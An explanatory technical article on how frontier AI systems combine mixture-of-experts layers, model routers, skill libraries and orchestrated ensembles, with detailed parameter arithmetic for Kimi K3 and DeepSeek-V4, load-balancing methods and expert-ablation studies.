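# Mixtures of experts, model routers, skill libraries and orchestrated ensembles in frontier AI systems

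## What the four components are and where each sits in a system

A composite AI system combines several parts that a developer can change separately, such as models, routers, tools, skills and agents. The user sees a single assistant, but behind it there may be a program that decides which model answers, a model with hundreds of small sub-networks in each layer, a folder of written procedures, and a dozen more copies of the model working on parts of the task.

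Frontier AI systems divide work and combine results mainly through four components. Experts are parallel sub-networks inside one layer of a model, only a few of which run for each piece of text. A model router chooses which complete model answers a request. A skill library holds stored procedures, in text or code, that a model loads when a task calls for them. In an ensemble, a rule or another model combines the outputs of several model runs into one. Ensembles often work under an orchestrator, a model or program that divides a task, assigns the parts and assembles the results.

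People build systems this way largely to save money and to keep control. A single model has one price, one speed and one level of accuracy for every request. In *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems*, Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic (2026) built composite systems for object detection, question answering and mathematics. Their accuracy was lower than a single model's, but within 2.5 to 4 percentage points of it, and they cut delay by up to 60% and cost by up to 71%. It is harder to settle whether a composite system can do something that its best model can't do alone.

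### Inside the model

A language model is a long calculation. Its parameters are numbers set during training and fixed afterwards. It reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or a piece of one. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which publishes as Kimi (2026), released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that anyone can download. According to its model card, K3 has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens and turns each one into a list of 7,168 numbers.

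That list then passes through a stack of transformer layers, 93 of them in K3. Each layer has two halves. Attention moves information between tokens, so that the numbers for "it" can include information from the noun that "it" refers to. The feed-forward block then processes each token's list separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces this single block with many parallel ones, called experts, as *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) describes. A small learned function called a gate scores the experts for each token and adds up the outputs of the few with the highest scores. Papers often call the gate a router, which makes it easy to confuse with a model router. A model without experts is called dense.

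A mixture of experts has two parameter counts. Total parameters are all the weights the model stores, and active parameters are the smaller number that process each token. K3 has 104 billion active parameters, under 4% of its total. Developers still build dense models. The family in *K2-Horizon* (2026) ranges from a dense model with 0.9 billion parameters, small enough for a personal device, to a mixture of experts with 375 billion total parameters and 23 billion active.

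The difference matters because it affects compute, the amount of arithmetic a model needs. For dense models, researchers commonly estimate training compute at about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A dense model with 7 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens therefore takes about 4 × 10²² operations. *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) points out that this rule assumes every parameter takes part in processing every token. That isn't true of a mixture of experts, so the number of active parameters is a better value for N. Inference, which means running the finished model, takes roughly two operations per active parameter for each token, and every answer requires this compute again. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes mixture of experts as the main way production systems separate a model's capacity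 from the compute needed to run it.

### Around the model

A model on its own turns text into text and then stops. It keeps no memory between calls and cannot open a file. An agent is a model that works in a loop, with tools, towards a goal. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and control loop. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts open models, uses the shorthand "Agent = Model + Harness". The terms are not yet standard. Some engineers use "scaffolding" for the prompts and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop, while makers of coding products tend to use "harness" for everything that isn't the model.

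In the version of the loop that *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes, the harness first sets up the instructions and tools. It then assembles the conversation so far, calls the model and checks the output. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it and adds the result to the conversation. If the output is a final answer, the loop ends. When the conversation exceeds a set limit, the harness compresses it and continues. Products differ widely in what they put inside this loop. Of the five coding harnesses in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), OpenHands CLI starts with 4 built-in tools and Gemini CLI with 34.

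A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. An agent's score depends on both the model and the harness, so a table of results should name both. On Moonshot's own coding benchmark, K3 scores 72.9 in Moonshot's harness and 73.7 in Claude Code, the harness made by its competitor Anthropic. Changing the harness made little difference in this case, which could only be established by testing both.

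### One request, from start to finish

Suppose a programmer attaches a project of a few hundred files and types "find the bug in this program and fix it".

A model router, if the system has one, reads each request before any model in the pool begins to answer and sends it to one of them. Gravara and colleagues point out that this is efficient when the router judges the request correctly but reduces accuracy when it doesn't. The router can be much smaller than the models it chooses among. In *Beyond Query Memorization* (2026), the router was built from a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and its pool included Kimi K2, which has a trillion. Several models in that pool were mixtures of experts, so once the router had chosen one of these, the model made many further choices among its own experts. Many coding tools let the user choose the model instead. In Kimi Code, Moonshot's harness, the user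 does this with a typed command.

The timing of the choice also matters. Moonshot trained K3 on conversations that preserve the model's earlier reasoning, and warns that quality may become "highly unstable" if a session that began with another model switches to K3 partway through. A router that chooses once, at the start of a session, avoids this problem, but one that reconsiders at every step could cause it.

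The harness now sends the request to the chosen model, along with instructions and descriptions of the tools. If the model is K3, a gate in each of 92 of its 93 layers (the other is dense) picks 16 of 896 experts for each token, which makes 1,472 picks per token. Two shared experts in each of these layers also run for every token. A reply of 2,000 tokens involves nearly three million picks. None of them is a decision about the bug, because each gate receives only the numbers for one token at a time in its own layer.

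The model may first write a request for a skill. The Hugging Face glossary gives the example of a package for the whole job of "investigate this bug, form a hypothesis, write a fix". Loading the skill adds its text to the model's context without changing the model's parameters.

According to *Agentic Much?* (2026), a coding agent typically searches the project for the relevant code, edits it until it compiles, and continues until the tests pass. At each step the model only writes out which tool to use and with what inputs, and the harness runs the tool. Before running it, the harness can check permissions, validate the inputs or wait for a person to approve (*Code as Agent Harness*, 2026).

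On a big enough job, the model may also act as orchestrator. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* has commands to start sub-agents, list them, wait for them and end them. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes a sub-agent as "a specialised instance delegated a bounded task in its own context window". The context window is the text a model can take in at once. One sub-agent might reproduce the crash while another reads the project's history. Moonshot reports that K3 ran more than 20 sub-agents at once in an analysis of 391 gravitational-wave events. The orchestrator could also have three agents each write a complete fix, then test all three fixes and keep one that passes. This arrangement is an ensemble, because the agents each do the whole job instead of dividing it.

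Even if the fix is good, you can't tell from the finished patch which component was responsible. The chosen model might have managed with no skill and no helpers, or the tests might have rescued a mediocre model by throwing out its bad attempts. Published scores can also mix the components together. In Moonshot's evaluations, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ran with a fallback, which means that a different model took over when a safety classifier flagged a request. This happened on 35% of the tasks in the benchmark SWE-Marathon, so the score listed for Claude Fable 5 reflects the work of two models. Moonshot concedes that the fallback may have lowered it.

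Suppose the fix is bad, or the agent deleted a file while producing a good one. Nobody can usefully review the gates' three million picks, so checks have to go where there is something readable, such as the router's choice, the text of the skill, a tool request before it runs, a sub-agent's result before the orchestrator relies on it, or the final patch. Tests on the patch would not catch the deleted file if no test needed it. Anyone who builds or evaluates such a system has to ask which part its ability comes from and where to check its work.

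### The components side by side

| | Expert | Model router | Skill library | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object of the choice | A few sub-networks within one layer | One complete model | A stored procedure | One output from several, or a blend of them |
| How often | Every token, in every layer with experts | Usually once per request | Whenever a task calls for it | Once per task or part of a task, after the runs finish |
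| Mechanism | The gate's learned scores; the highest few win | A written rule or a small learned model | The model asks for a skill, or a person does | A vote, a score, a test, or a model that judges or merges |
| Joint training of the parts | Yes, gate and experts together | Usually none; the router comes after the models | Usually none | Usually none |
| Can a person read the choice? | Only as expert numbers, which explain little | Yes, as a model's name in a log | Yes, and the procedure as well | Yes, though a judging model's reasons may stay unclear |
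| Who can change the part after release | The developer, or anyone who can retrain downloaded weights | Whoever operates the service | The operator, and often the user | Whoever controls the harness or orchestrator |

The components differ most sharply in the row on joint training. Training involves calculating how a small change in each parameter would change the error, which requires an unbroken chain of smooth calculations from the error back to the parameter. The gate and experts meet this requirement, but a search engine or a code interpreter breaks the chain, so developers have to tune a system that contains one by other means.

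Still, "usually none" is becoming less true. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) reports that developers now give frontier models their later training with specific harnesses in the loop, so moving such a model to another harness may change more than the software around it. The last row also has a drawback, because the parts that are easiest to repair are also the easiest to alter without anyone noticing. The Hugging Face glossary notes that at inference a prompt is "just text" that a developer can edit and redeploy, whereas a mistake in what the model saw during training means training again.

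### Where the ideas came from

All four components are older than the systems that now contain them. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991) trained several small networks together with a gating network that learned which of them should handle each case. They tested the method on telling apart four vowels recorded from 75 speakers, and different experts came to concentrate on different pairs of similar vowels. Neural-network researchers called the wider family of methods that pool several predictors "committee machines", whether the pooling used a fixed rule such as averaging or a gate that depended on the input. Skills have an ancestor in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from reward. In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) defined an "option" as a way of acting, a condition for stopping and a set of situations in which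 it may start. In their example of opening a door, the agent reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, stops once the door is open, and considers the option only where there is a door. The best-known statement of the view that the whole system is the thing to design is *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, a post from Berkeley by Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024). It gives a hypothetical example in which a model solves 30% of programming-contest problems. Tripling the model's training budget might raise that to 35%, while a system that samples many answers and tests each one might reach 80%.

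### Experts are not a team of specialists

In 1991 an expert was a whole network that produced a whole answer. In Mixtral 8x7B, released in December 2023, an expert is one of eight feed-forward blocks in each layer. Many people now picture a mixture of experts as a panel of complete models, one for law, one for code, one for chemistry, partly because names like Mixtral 8x7B suggest eight models of 7 billion parameters each, or 56 billion in all. Mixtral has 47 billion, of which 13 billion are active for each token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the total is lower because the model has a single set of attention layers and repeats only the feed-forward blocks, running two of the eight for each token. If s is the part that every token uses and e is one expert's share summed over all the layers, then s + 8e = 47 and s + 2e = 13, which gives about 5.7 billion for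 e and 1.7 billion for s. (The guide's own rough split, 5 billion for attention and 5.25 billion per expert, would make 15.5 billion active, so it can't be quite right.) Each layer's gate chooses its experts separately, and the third expert in one layer has no special connection to the third expert in the next, so e is a sum over separate blocks rather than the size of a single component.

Newer designs resemble a panel of experts even less. *Tying the Loop* (2026) lists 128 experts for Qwen3, 256 for DeepSeek-V3 and 384 for Kimi K2. K3 has 896, each with about 33 million parameters based on the dimensions in its model card, or roughly 1/85,000 of the model. The 0.6-billion-parameter router in *Beyond Query Memorization* is about 18 times as large as one of K3's experts.

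An expert also can't do much without its gate. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) tested this on one model by interfering with the gate while always running eight experts per token. Keeping the gate's choice of experts but discarding its weights raised perplexity, which increases as a model gets worse at predicting text, by 49.7%. Drawing experts at random in proportion to the gate's scores, instead of taking the top eight, raised it by 310%. Ignoring the gate entirely when choosing experts raised it by 1,667%. These results suggest that this model's experts are not interchangeable generalists.

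A mixture of experts has to keep all its parameters in memory, even though few of them run for each token, because the next token may use any of the experts. Kimi recommends at least 64 accelerator chips for serving K3. An operator with separate specialist models could load only the ones needed for the day's work.

Experts can still differ in how useful they are for a given subject. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) describes ExpertLens, a method that selects the experts most relevant to a subject and further trains only those. Training the selected experts gave a score of 64.6% on mathematics, against 60.8% for the same number of experts drawn at random from the full pool. The scores were 53.7% and 52.0% on medical questions, and 51.9% and 51.3% on satellite and aerial images. Experts drawn only from those ExpertLens had not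 selected did worse than the selected ones on medicine and the images, but matched them on mathematics. The mathematics result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model relies on a few dedicated experts for that subject.

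## Designing a mixture-of-experts layer

In a mixture-of-experts layer, the gate first multiplies a token's list of numbers, x, by a matrix with one row of weights, wᵢ, for each of the N experts. A fixed function then turns each of the N raw scores into a positive number. Kimi K3 uses the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. DeepSeek's latest model family, described in the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), uses the square root of the softplus function.

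The layer then keeps the K experts with the highest scores, rescales those scores so that they add up to one, and uses them to weight the experts' outputs:

sᵢ = sigmoid(wᵢ · x)

gᵢ = sᵢ ÷ (sum of the scores of the K chosen experts)

y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x) + Σ Hⱼ(x)

The first sum in the last line covers only the chosen experts. The second covers the shared experts H, which bypass the gate. Suppose four experts score 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, and K is two. The first two run, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the other two are skipped for this token.

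Each expert is a small network of three matrices. Two of them map the token's list of numbers to the expert's inner width. The expert applies a nonlinear function to both results and multiplies them number by number, and the third matrix maps the product back to the input width. In K3, the gate reads all 7,168 of a token's numbers, but another matrix compresses the token to 3,584 numbers before any routed expert reads it (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *GC-MoE K3*). The layer sums the 16 routed experts' short outputs, normalizes the sum, expands it to 7,168 numbers and adds the output of the two shared experts, which read the full list.

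A layer can also route tokens without a learned gate. In the first three layers of each DeepSeek-V4 model, a fixed formula selects experts based only on the token's ID, so each of those layers sends a given token to the same experts regardless of the surrounding text.

### Keeping every expert in use

With this procedure, a learned gate can end up using only a few of its experts. At the start of training the scores are close to random, and some experts happen to get more tokens than others. When an expert runs for a token, it contributes to the prediction, so training adjusts its weights to reduce the error. As the expert improves, the gate learns to score it higher and sends it still more tokens. Experts that never run don't get these adjustments, so they don't improve, and their weights take up memory without contributing to predictions. A developer can detect this collapse by counting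 the tokens sent to each expert, because a few counts will be very large and many will be near zero.

The oldest remedy still in common use dates from 2017 and adds a penalty to the error that training tries to reduce:

L = L(text) + α · N · Σ fᵢPᵢ

Here fᵢ is the share of tokens that expert i received, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the gate assigned to that expert. With four experts and one active per token, N · Σ fᵢPᵢ equals 1 when use is perfectly even and 4 when everything goes to one expert. Because fᵢ is calculated by counting tokens, it doesn't change smoothly with the gate's weights, so the correction acts through Pᵢ and pushes hardest against the busiest experts.

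The weight α is hard to set. If it is too small, the gate still collapses, and if it is too large, training favours balance among the experts over predicting text. Using the experts equally may also not suit the data. *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts* (2026) studied this with very simple experts, fitted to data from a known mixture. A balancing penalty could make training succeed less often within the available steps, even when the true mixture used its experts equally. The penalty also spread the work across more experts. Models trained without it could be cut down to about as many experts as the true mixture had with almost no loss of accuracy, whereas strongly balanced models needed nearly all of theirs.

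DeepSeek's remedy leaves the error alone. It gives each expert a bias, bᵢ, and picks the K experts with the highest values of sᵢ + bᵢ. After each training step it adjusts every bias by a fixed amount γ:

bᵢ ← bᵢ + γ if expert i received less than its fair share, and bᵢ − γ if it received more

The bias affects only which experts run, and their weights still come from the original scores. In the toy example, a bias of −0.7 on the overloaded first expert would select the second and third instead, with weights of 0.67 and 0.33. In V4, γ is 0.001. DeepSeek also keeps a small penalty, with a weight of 0.0001, because a bias that balances the whole batch can still leave a single document's tokens concentrated on a few experts.

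*Slicing and Dicing* (Li, Rothermel and colleagues, 2026) found that the fixed 0.001 step hurt models with several hundred experts, and suggests that it may be too coarse for them. This is plausible because, if the scores are probabilities that add up to one, the average score among 512 experts is about 0.002, so a single adjustment is about half the average score. For K3, which has 896 experts, Moonshot chose a method without a step size.

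That method, Quantile Balancing, comes from treating load balancing as an assignment problem. *MoE World Tour*, a translated blog post by Jianlin Su, describes the goal as finding the assignment of tokens to experts with the highest total score, where every token gets exactly K experts and every expert gets exactly the same number of tokens. A program could solve this directly during training. But a model generating text processes one token at a time and can't balance it against tokens that don't exist yet, as another translated post on Su's blog, kexue.fm, points out. Biases avoid this problem. Neitemeier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts*, prove that there is always a set of biases that makes the ordinary top-K choice match the best balanced assignment, apart from ties.

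To find the biases, let τₜ be the (K+1)th highest value of s + b for token t. Expert i makes the cut for that token when sₜᵢ + bᵢ is above τₜ, which is the same as saying that bᵢ is above τₜ − sₜᵢ. A balanced expert should make the cut for a fraction K/N of the tokens. So the method collects τₜ − sₜᵢ for every token in the batch and puts the new bias at the point that this fraction falls below:

bᵢ ← the K/N quantile of (τₜ − sₜᵢ) over all tokens t

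For K3, K/N is 16/896, or one token in 56. The thresholds move when the biases do, so the calculation repeats at every step.

In a large training run, no single chip holds the whole batch, so finding the quantile takes some care. One approach averages the quantiles each chip calculates for its own tokens, but this does not generally give the quantile of the whole batch. Kimi approximates it closely by pooling a 1,000-bin histogram for each expert across chips. Neitemeier and colleagues found an efficient way to calculate the exact value and compared it with averaging on a model with 7.5 billion parameters and 256 experts. With the exact value, the busiest expert's load over a whole training step was 1.74 times its fair share, down from 1.92 with averaging, and prediction improved on all six test sets.

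Balance is easier to achieve over a whole step than within the small batches that chips process together, where the busiest expert in the same model still had 6.4 times its fair share. A single bias cannot suit both a batch of computer code and a batch of French. Neitemeier and colleagues therefore added each small batch's imbalance to the gate's training signal, which reduced the figure to about 4.5 in the 100-billion-token runs. In a longer run of 500 billion tokens, the correction again improved local balance but made balance over the whole step somewhat worse. Average accuracy was 48.6% with the correction and 48.3% without it, but this difference means little because these are single runs at one model size.

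The choice of load-balancing method probably matters little for quality, as long as there is one. *Slicing and Dicing* found no clear winner among the settings it tested with up to 128 experts, though a weak penalty with no bias adjustment did worst. Letting experts accept every token the gate sends them helped slightly but consistently. If each expert's intake is capped instead, surplus tokens may skip the experts in that layer altogether.

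### How many experts, and how small

A designer with a fixed budget of compute per token mainly has to choose how large to make each expert and how many to store. Most earlier studies varied these together. *Slicing and Dicing* varied them separately in more than 2,000 training runs, on models with 10 million to 300 million active parameters and up to 6.6 billion in total. It measured an expert's size by its granularity g, the expert's inner width divided by that of the ordinary feed-forward block it replaces. The runs covered granularities from 1 down to 1/64 and from 2 to 1,024 experts per layer. Each model ran 1/g experts per token, for example four experts of a quarter size, so compute per token did not change with granularity.

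More experts helped at every size where the models had enough training compute to beat dense ones. The gains continued up to the largest ratio tested, at which a layer stored 128 times as many expert parameters as it used for a token. K3's ratio is 56 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's is 64, both within the tested range. The gains seem to come from the extra parameters, since quality fell when a dense block was split into pieces that all ran, with no parameters added.

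The best size for an expert depended on the number of active parameters and hardly at all on the number of experts stored. It was between a quarter and a half of a full block for models with 50 million active parameters, between an eighth and a quarter at 110 million, and an eighth or less at 300 million. Running a single full-size expert did worse than the trend predicted, possibly because the gate then cannot compare two experts on the same token. A designer can therefore set the expert size from the active parameters and then store as many experts as memory allows.

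*Slicing and Dicing* found no gain from mixing large and small experts in one layer, and shared experts gave equal or slightly worse results in every configuration. The shared-expert result contradicts a 2025 scaling law by Zhao and colleagues, who called shared experts essential and put the best number of active experts at about seven regardless of scale. Tian and colleagues, also in 2025, recommended much smaller experts. *Slicing and Dicing* suggests that Zhao's constants may fit one regime too closely, and that Tian's advice may reflect a design that tied expert size to expert count.

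The study doesn't settle the question. Its largest models had about 1/350 as many active parameters as K3, and they trained on roughly 20 tokens per active parameter, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on more than 600. Both K3 and V4 have shared experts, which may also save time in a way that a comparison of quality at equal compute would miss. In the K3 implementation by Li, Wang and colleagues, chips compute the shared experts while the routed tokens are still moving between chips, using time they might otherwise spend waiting.

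An elaborate gate is hard to justify on present evidence. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) reports 62 experiments on models with 76 to 84 million parameters in the main configurations. It compares five gate designs that match tokens to experts by the angle between two vectors. Some of these designs route each token several times within a layer. After training on 1.64 billion tokens, three runs of each design gave perplexities between 33.93 and 34.72, and the designs passed a formal test of equivalence. An ordinary gate with 5.3 times as many gate parameters reached 32.76, but most of its lead disappeared when an angle-based gate had the same number of parameters. Even a gate with random, frozen preferences reached 35.03, and one that picked experts by a token's position reached 36.04.

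A dense model that did the same work per token scored 34.49, in the middle of the five designs, so the experts were adding very little at this scale and the gate had little chance to matter. (A dense model with as many total parameters reached 29.36, using about 93 times the feed-forward compute.) Still, freezing a random gate from the start did much less damage than ignoring a gate after training. If the gate is random from the beginning, the experts adapt to whatever tokens they get. Changing the gate after they have adapted sends them tokens they were not trained to process. DeepSeek's use of a fixed formula for routing in V4's first three layers suggests that experts in large models can also adapt, to some extent, to a gate that isn't learned.

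The last main choice is whether experts should read the token's full list of numbers or a compressed one. Compression halves the size of K3's experts and the data they exchange, which makes room for more experts. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes the design as essentially the one in Nemotron 3 Ultra. Compression also puts more matrix multiplications in a row, and at K3's size the numbers passing through them can grow out of control. K3 therefore rescales the experts' summed output and uses a function inside each expert whose output stays between -100 and 100.

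*Grouped Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Chinese company Meituan, takes compression further by splitting the token's list into several groups, each with its own gate and experts. From power-law curves fitted over a sixteenfold range of sparsity, the team estimates that a standard design with small experts needs a ratio of stored to active experts about 1.79 times as high to predict text equally well. A grouped model with 69 billion parameters beat the standard design on all 13 benchmarks after 5 trillion training tokens, and the compressed design on 10 of 13 after 1.4 trillion. These results are good, but they come from the team that invented the method.

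Moonshot AI reports a larger figure in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, where it says K3 makes about 2.5 times better use of training compute than its predecessor, K2. That figure also includes the effects of new attention, new connections between layers, and revised data and training recipes, so it doesn't show how much K3 gains from having 896 experts.

### Kimi K3's size, counted from its dimensions

K3's published dimensions are enough to calculate most of its parameter count. Each routed expert has three matrices of 3,584 × 3,072, or 33.0 million weights. The 896 routed experts in a layer hold 29.6 billion weights, and those in all 92 layers with experts hold 2.72 trillion. The full-width shared experts have 66.1 million weights each, which adds 12.2 billion across the model. The matrices that compress and expand the tokens add 4.7 billion and the gates add 0.6 billion, bringing the total to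 2.74 trillion. Kimi reports 2.78 trillion for the full model, which leaves about 40 billion for attention, the one dense layer, the vocabulary and the image encoder.

The active parameter count provides a check. The sixteen routed experts used in each of 92 layers contain 48.6 billion weights in total. Adding the shared experts, gates and compression matrices, which run for every token, gives 66.1 billion. The stated active count is 104.2 billion, which leaves about 38 billion. The two remainders are nearly equal, as they should be, because attention also runs for every token.

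| | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Layers with experts | 92 of 93 | 61 of 61 |
| Numbers per token | 7,168 | 7,168 |
| Numbers a routed expert reads | 3,584 | 7,168 |
| Inner width of an expert | 3,072 | 3,072 |
| Routed experts active per layer | 16 of 896 | 6 of 384 |
| Shared experts per layer | 2 | 1 |
| Weights in one routed expert | 33.0 million | 66.1 million |
| Routed weights in the model | 2.72 trillion | 1.55 trillion |
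| Stated total | 2.78 trillion | 1.6 trillion |
| Routed weights active per token | 48.6 billion | 24.2 billion |
| Stated active | 104.2 billion | 49 billion |

In both models, routed experts hold nearly all the stored weights but make up only about half of the weights that run for a token. This is why K3 stores 56 times as many experts as it activates, but only about 27 times as many parameters overall. By that overall ratio, K3 is less sparse than K2, which had 1.04 trillion parameters, 32.6 billion of them active. DeepSeek runs six large experts per layer, while Moonshot runs sixteen of half the size. (DeepSeek's report also uses "expert" for whole models that DeepSeek trains separately and then merges.) Moonshot released K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, in November 2026, and the main change Raschka describes is to attention in 24 layers.

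Outsiders can't repeat this arithmetic for the strongest closed models. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 describes those models as sparse mixtures of experts but doesn't give the number of experts or parameters. OpenAI withheld the size and architecture of GPT-4 from its 2023 report, but has published full dimensions for models whose weights it released, such as gpt-oss in 2025. Anthropic appears not to have published the size or architecture of Claude. The parameter counts that circulate online for closed models are therefore estimates, and outsiders can't test how much of a closed model's ability comes from its experts.

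### What sparsity costs

The most obvious drawback is memory use. K3 stores its expert weights in a 4-bit format, with one extra 8-bit scale for every 32 weights, so the routed experts alone occupy about 1.45 terabytes. They would need 5.4 terabytes at 16 bits per weight, which is common in training. When memory is short, the model either fails to load or loads but leaves too little room for users' conversations.

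A chip has to fetch an expert's weights from memory whether one token needs them or a hundred do. *GC-MoE K3* reports timings for one K3 layer spread over 32 chips, each with 28 of the 896 experts, and fed artificial inputs. With two tokens per chip, each expert had about one token to process on average, and the layer took 128 microseconds. With 128 tokens per chip, each expert had about 73, and the layer took 240 microseconds, less than twice as long for 64 times the work. An operator with few users at once therefore has a high cost per token, because it pays almost the full price of the hardware for chips that do little arithmetic.

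The chosen experts usually sit on different chips, so each layer has to send them copies of the token and collect the results. For each token, K3 sends 16 copies of 3,584 numbers per layer, or 57,344 numbers, half as many as it would without compression. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has fewer active experts but does not compress, sends 43,008. In the *GC-MoE K3* implementation, which sends 8-bit numbers out and 16-bit numbers back, K3 can move up to about 16 megabytes between chips for each token it processes.

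Uneven loads make this worse, because the layer can't finish until its busiest chip does. Some chips sit idle at every layer, and speed changes with the kind of text. Moonshot released a library called MoonEP in July 2026 to address this. According to Open Source For You, it monitors the gate's choices as they come in and copies busy experts to other chips in advance, so that every chip gets the same amount of work. Wang and colleagues get a similar result from the architecture, by putting all of a group's experts on one chip. Every token goes to every group, so the traffic between chips no longer depends on what the gate picks. DeepSeek wrote software that lets chips keep calculating while data are in transit.

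DeepSeek reports that V4's training suffered repeated loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the prediction error. Going back to an earlier saved copy of the model helped for a while, but the spikes returned. The engineers traced them to extreme values in the expert layers, which the gate seemed to make worse. They had success with two measures: they stopped updating the gate's choices in lockstep with the rest of the network, and they suppressed the extreme values directly. They say they don't fully understand why either works.

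Reinforcement learning brings a further difficulty. In this stage a model writes answers, and training raises the probability of those that earned a reward. Laboratories usually use two programs for it. A fast inference program writes the answers, and a training program recalculates the probability of each token before it adjusts the weights. The size of the adjustment depends on the ratio

r = p(training) ÷ p(inference)

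which should be exactly 1 for every token until the weights change. In practice the two programs round their numbers differently. *GC-MoE K3* has a small example: some software applies the gate's weight before an expert's last matrix and some applies it afterwards. On paper the results are identical, but with rounding they aren't.

In a dense model such differences usually stay tiny. A gate can magnify them because it either selects an expert or doesn't. If the sixteenth and seventeenth experts have almost the same score, a rounding error in the last digit can swap them and send the token to a different expert. K3 has 92 layers in which this can happen. If the programs disagreed in one layer in a thousand, about 9% of tokens would go through a different set of experts somewhere. Many swaps will be harmless, since the expert at the cut-off has one of the smallest weights. But the altered output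 feeds into all the later gates, and some tokens end up with a ratio far from 1. Training then makes corrections for choices that were never made when the answer was generated.

Developers first see this as a growing gap between the two programs' probabilities for the same text. Rewards may keep rising for some time before they suddenly fall. The most direct test is to log which experts each program picked and count how often the choices match.

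One remedy is to make the training and inference programs match. DeepSeek built its software so that training and inference give bit-for-bit identical results, and so that a token's result doesn't depend on which other tokens share its batch. Moonshot trains K3 in the released model's low-precision format from the first stage after pre-training, which removes one source of disagreement. A developer can also record which experts ran while the model was writing and make the training program use the same ones. For K3, this requires storing 1,472 expert IDs for every token the model writes. It doesn't fix differences between hosting companies' outputs after release, because no training program is involved at that point.

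## Finding out what individual experts do

To find out whether an expert has an identifiable ability, a researcher can either count how often the gate selects it for a certain kind of input, or switch it off and measure what the model loses. Counting takes much less work, since the gate makes its choices anyway and a program only has to record them. But a count shows only where the tokens went, and the model might have done just as well if they had gone to other experts.

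Selection isn't good evidence that the gate picked the best expert, because training calculates the error only for the experts that ran and doesn't test how the others would have done. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, retrained only the last layer's gate in Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B. This changed how often the models solved competition mathematics problems within several attempts, which suggests that the old gates had sent some tokens to the wrong experts.

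Researchers can switch an expert off by removing it from the gate's list, so that the next-best expert takes over, or by letting the gate choose as usual and replacing the expert's output with zeros. The first method tests whether another expert can replace it, and the second tests whether performance depends on its contribution at all. Both methods need a control, because removing several hundred experts may do some damage whichever ones they are. Researchers should therefore also remove random sets of the same size from the same layers. It also helps to test an unrelated ability, to check whether the experts are specialized or needed for every task.

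### Vision experts that vision didn't need

Ge, Li and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Lit Up but Not Needed* on three models that read images and text: Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, Kimi-VL-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. These models turn an image into up to 1,280 tokens, which pass through the same layers as the text.

They began by counting. Image tokens outnumbered text tokens 18 to 1 in the Qwen3-VL inputs, so raw counts would have made most experts look like vision experts. They therefore calculated two separate shares for each expert e. P(e | image) is the fraction of a layer's image-token selections that go to it, and P(e | text) is the same fraction for text. With E experts in a layer, an expert counted as vision-exclusive if

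P(e | image) > 10 × P(e | text) and P(e | image) > 1/E

In a layer of 128 experts, an equal share (1/E) is about 0.8%, so an expert with 1.5% of the image selections and 0.1% of the text selections qualifies. The 727 experts that qualified in Qwen3-VL together received a quarter of all image-token selections and 0.6% of text-token selections. From these counts, almost anyone would assume they were the model's visual system.

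Ge and colleagues then removed all 727. Accuracy on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the picture, stayed at 92.5%. On V*, which has questions about small objects, it rose from 83.3% to 84.2%. Removing random sets of 727 did more harm. The changes below are in percentage points, averaged over five visual tests.

| | Qwen3-VL | Kimi-VL | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 6,144 | 1,664 | 3,840 |
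| Vision-exclusive experts | 727 | 144 | 123 |
| Change without the vision-exclusive experts | −0.8 | +1.8 | −1.0 |
| Change without as many random experts | −2.4 | +0.2 | −1.0 |
| Change with every routed expert off at image tokens | −3.0 | −2.0 | −25.5 |
| Change with every routed expert off at text tokens | −45.0 | −37.2 | −37.0 |

The last two rows come from what the paper calls scoped lesions, which switch experts off only while the model processes one kind of token. An ordinary ablation switches an expert off for every token, so it can't distinguish an expert that helps encode the picture from one that helps work out the answer.

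The method was most informative on the 16 experts in each Qwen3-VL layer that image tokens used most. Across the layers, 344 of these experts were vision-exclusive and 424 also served text, and the two groups had nearly equal shares of the image selections. Removing the 344 lowered performance over eight visual tests by 0.7 points, while removing the 424 lowered it by 31.5. When Ge and colleagues switched off the 424 only at image tokens, the loss was 1.0 point, compared with 30.0 when they did so only at text tokens (the question and the answer). Switching them off at text tokens also lowered the score on ARC-Easy, a test with no images, by 22 points, so the 424 are not vision specialists either.

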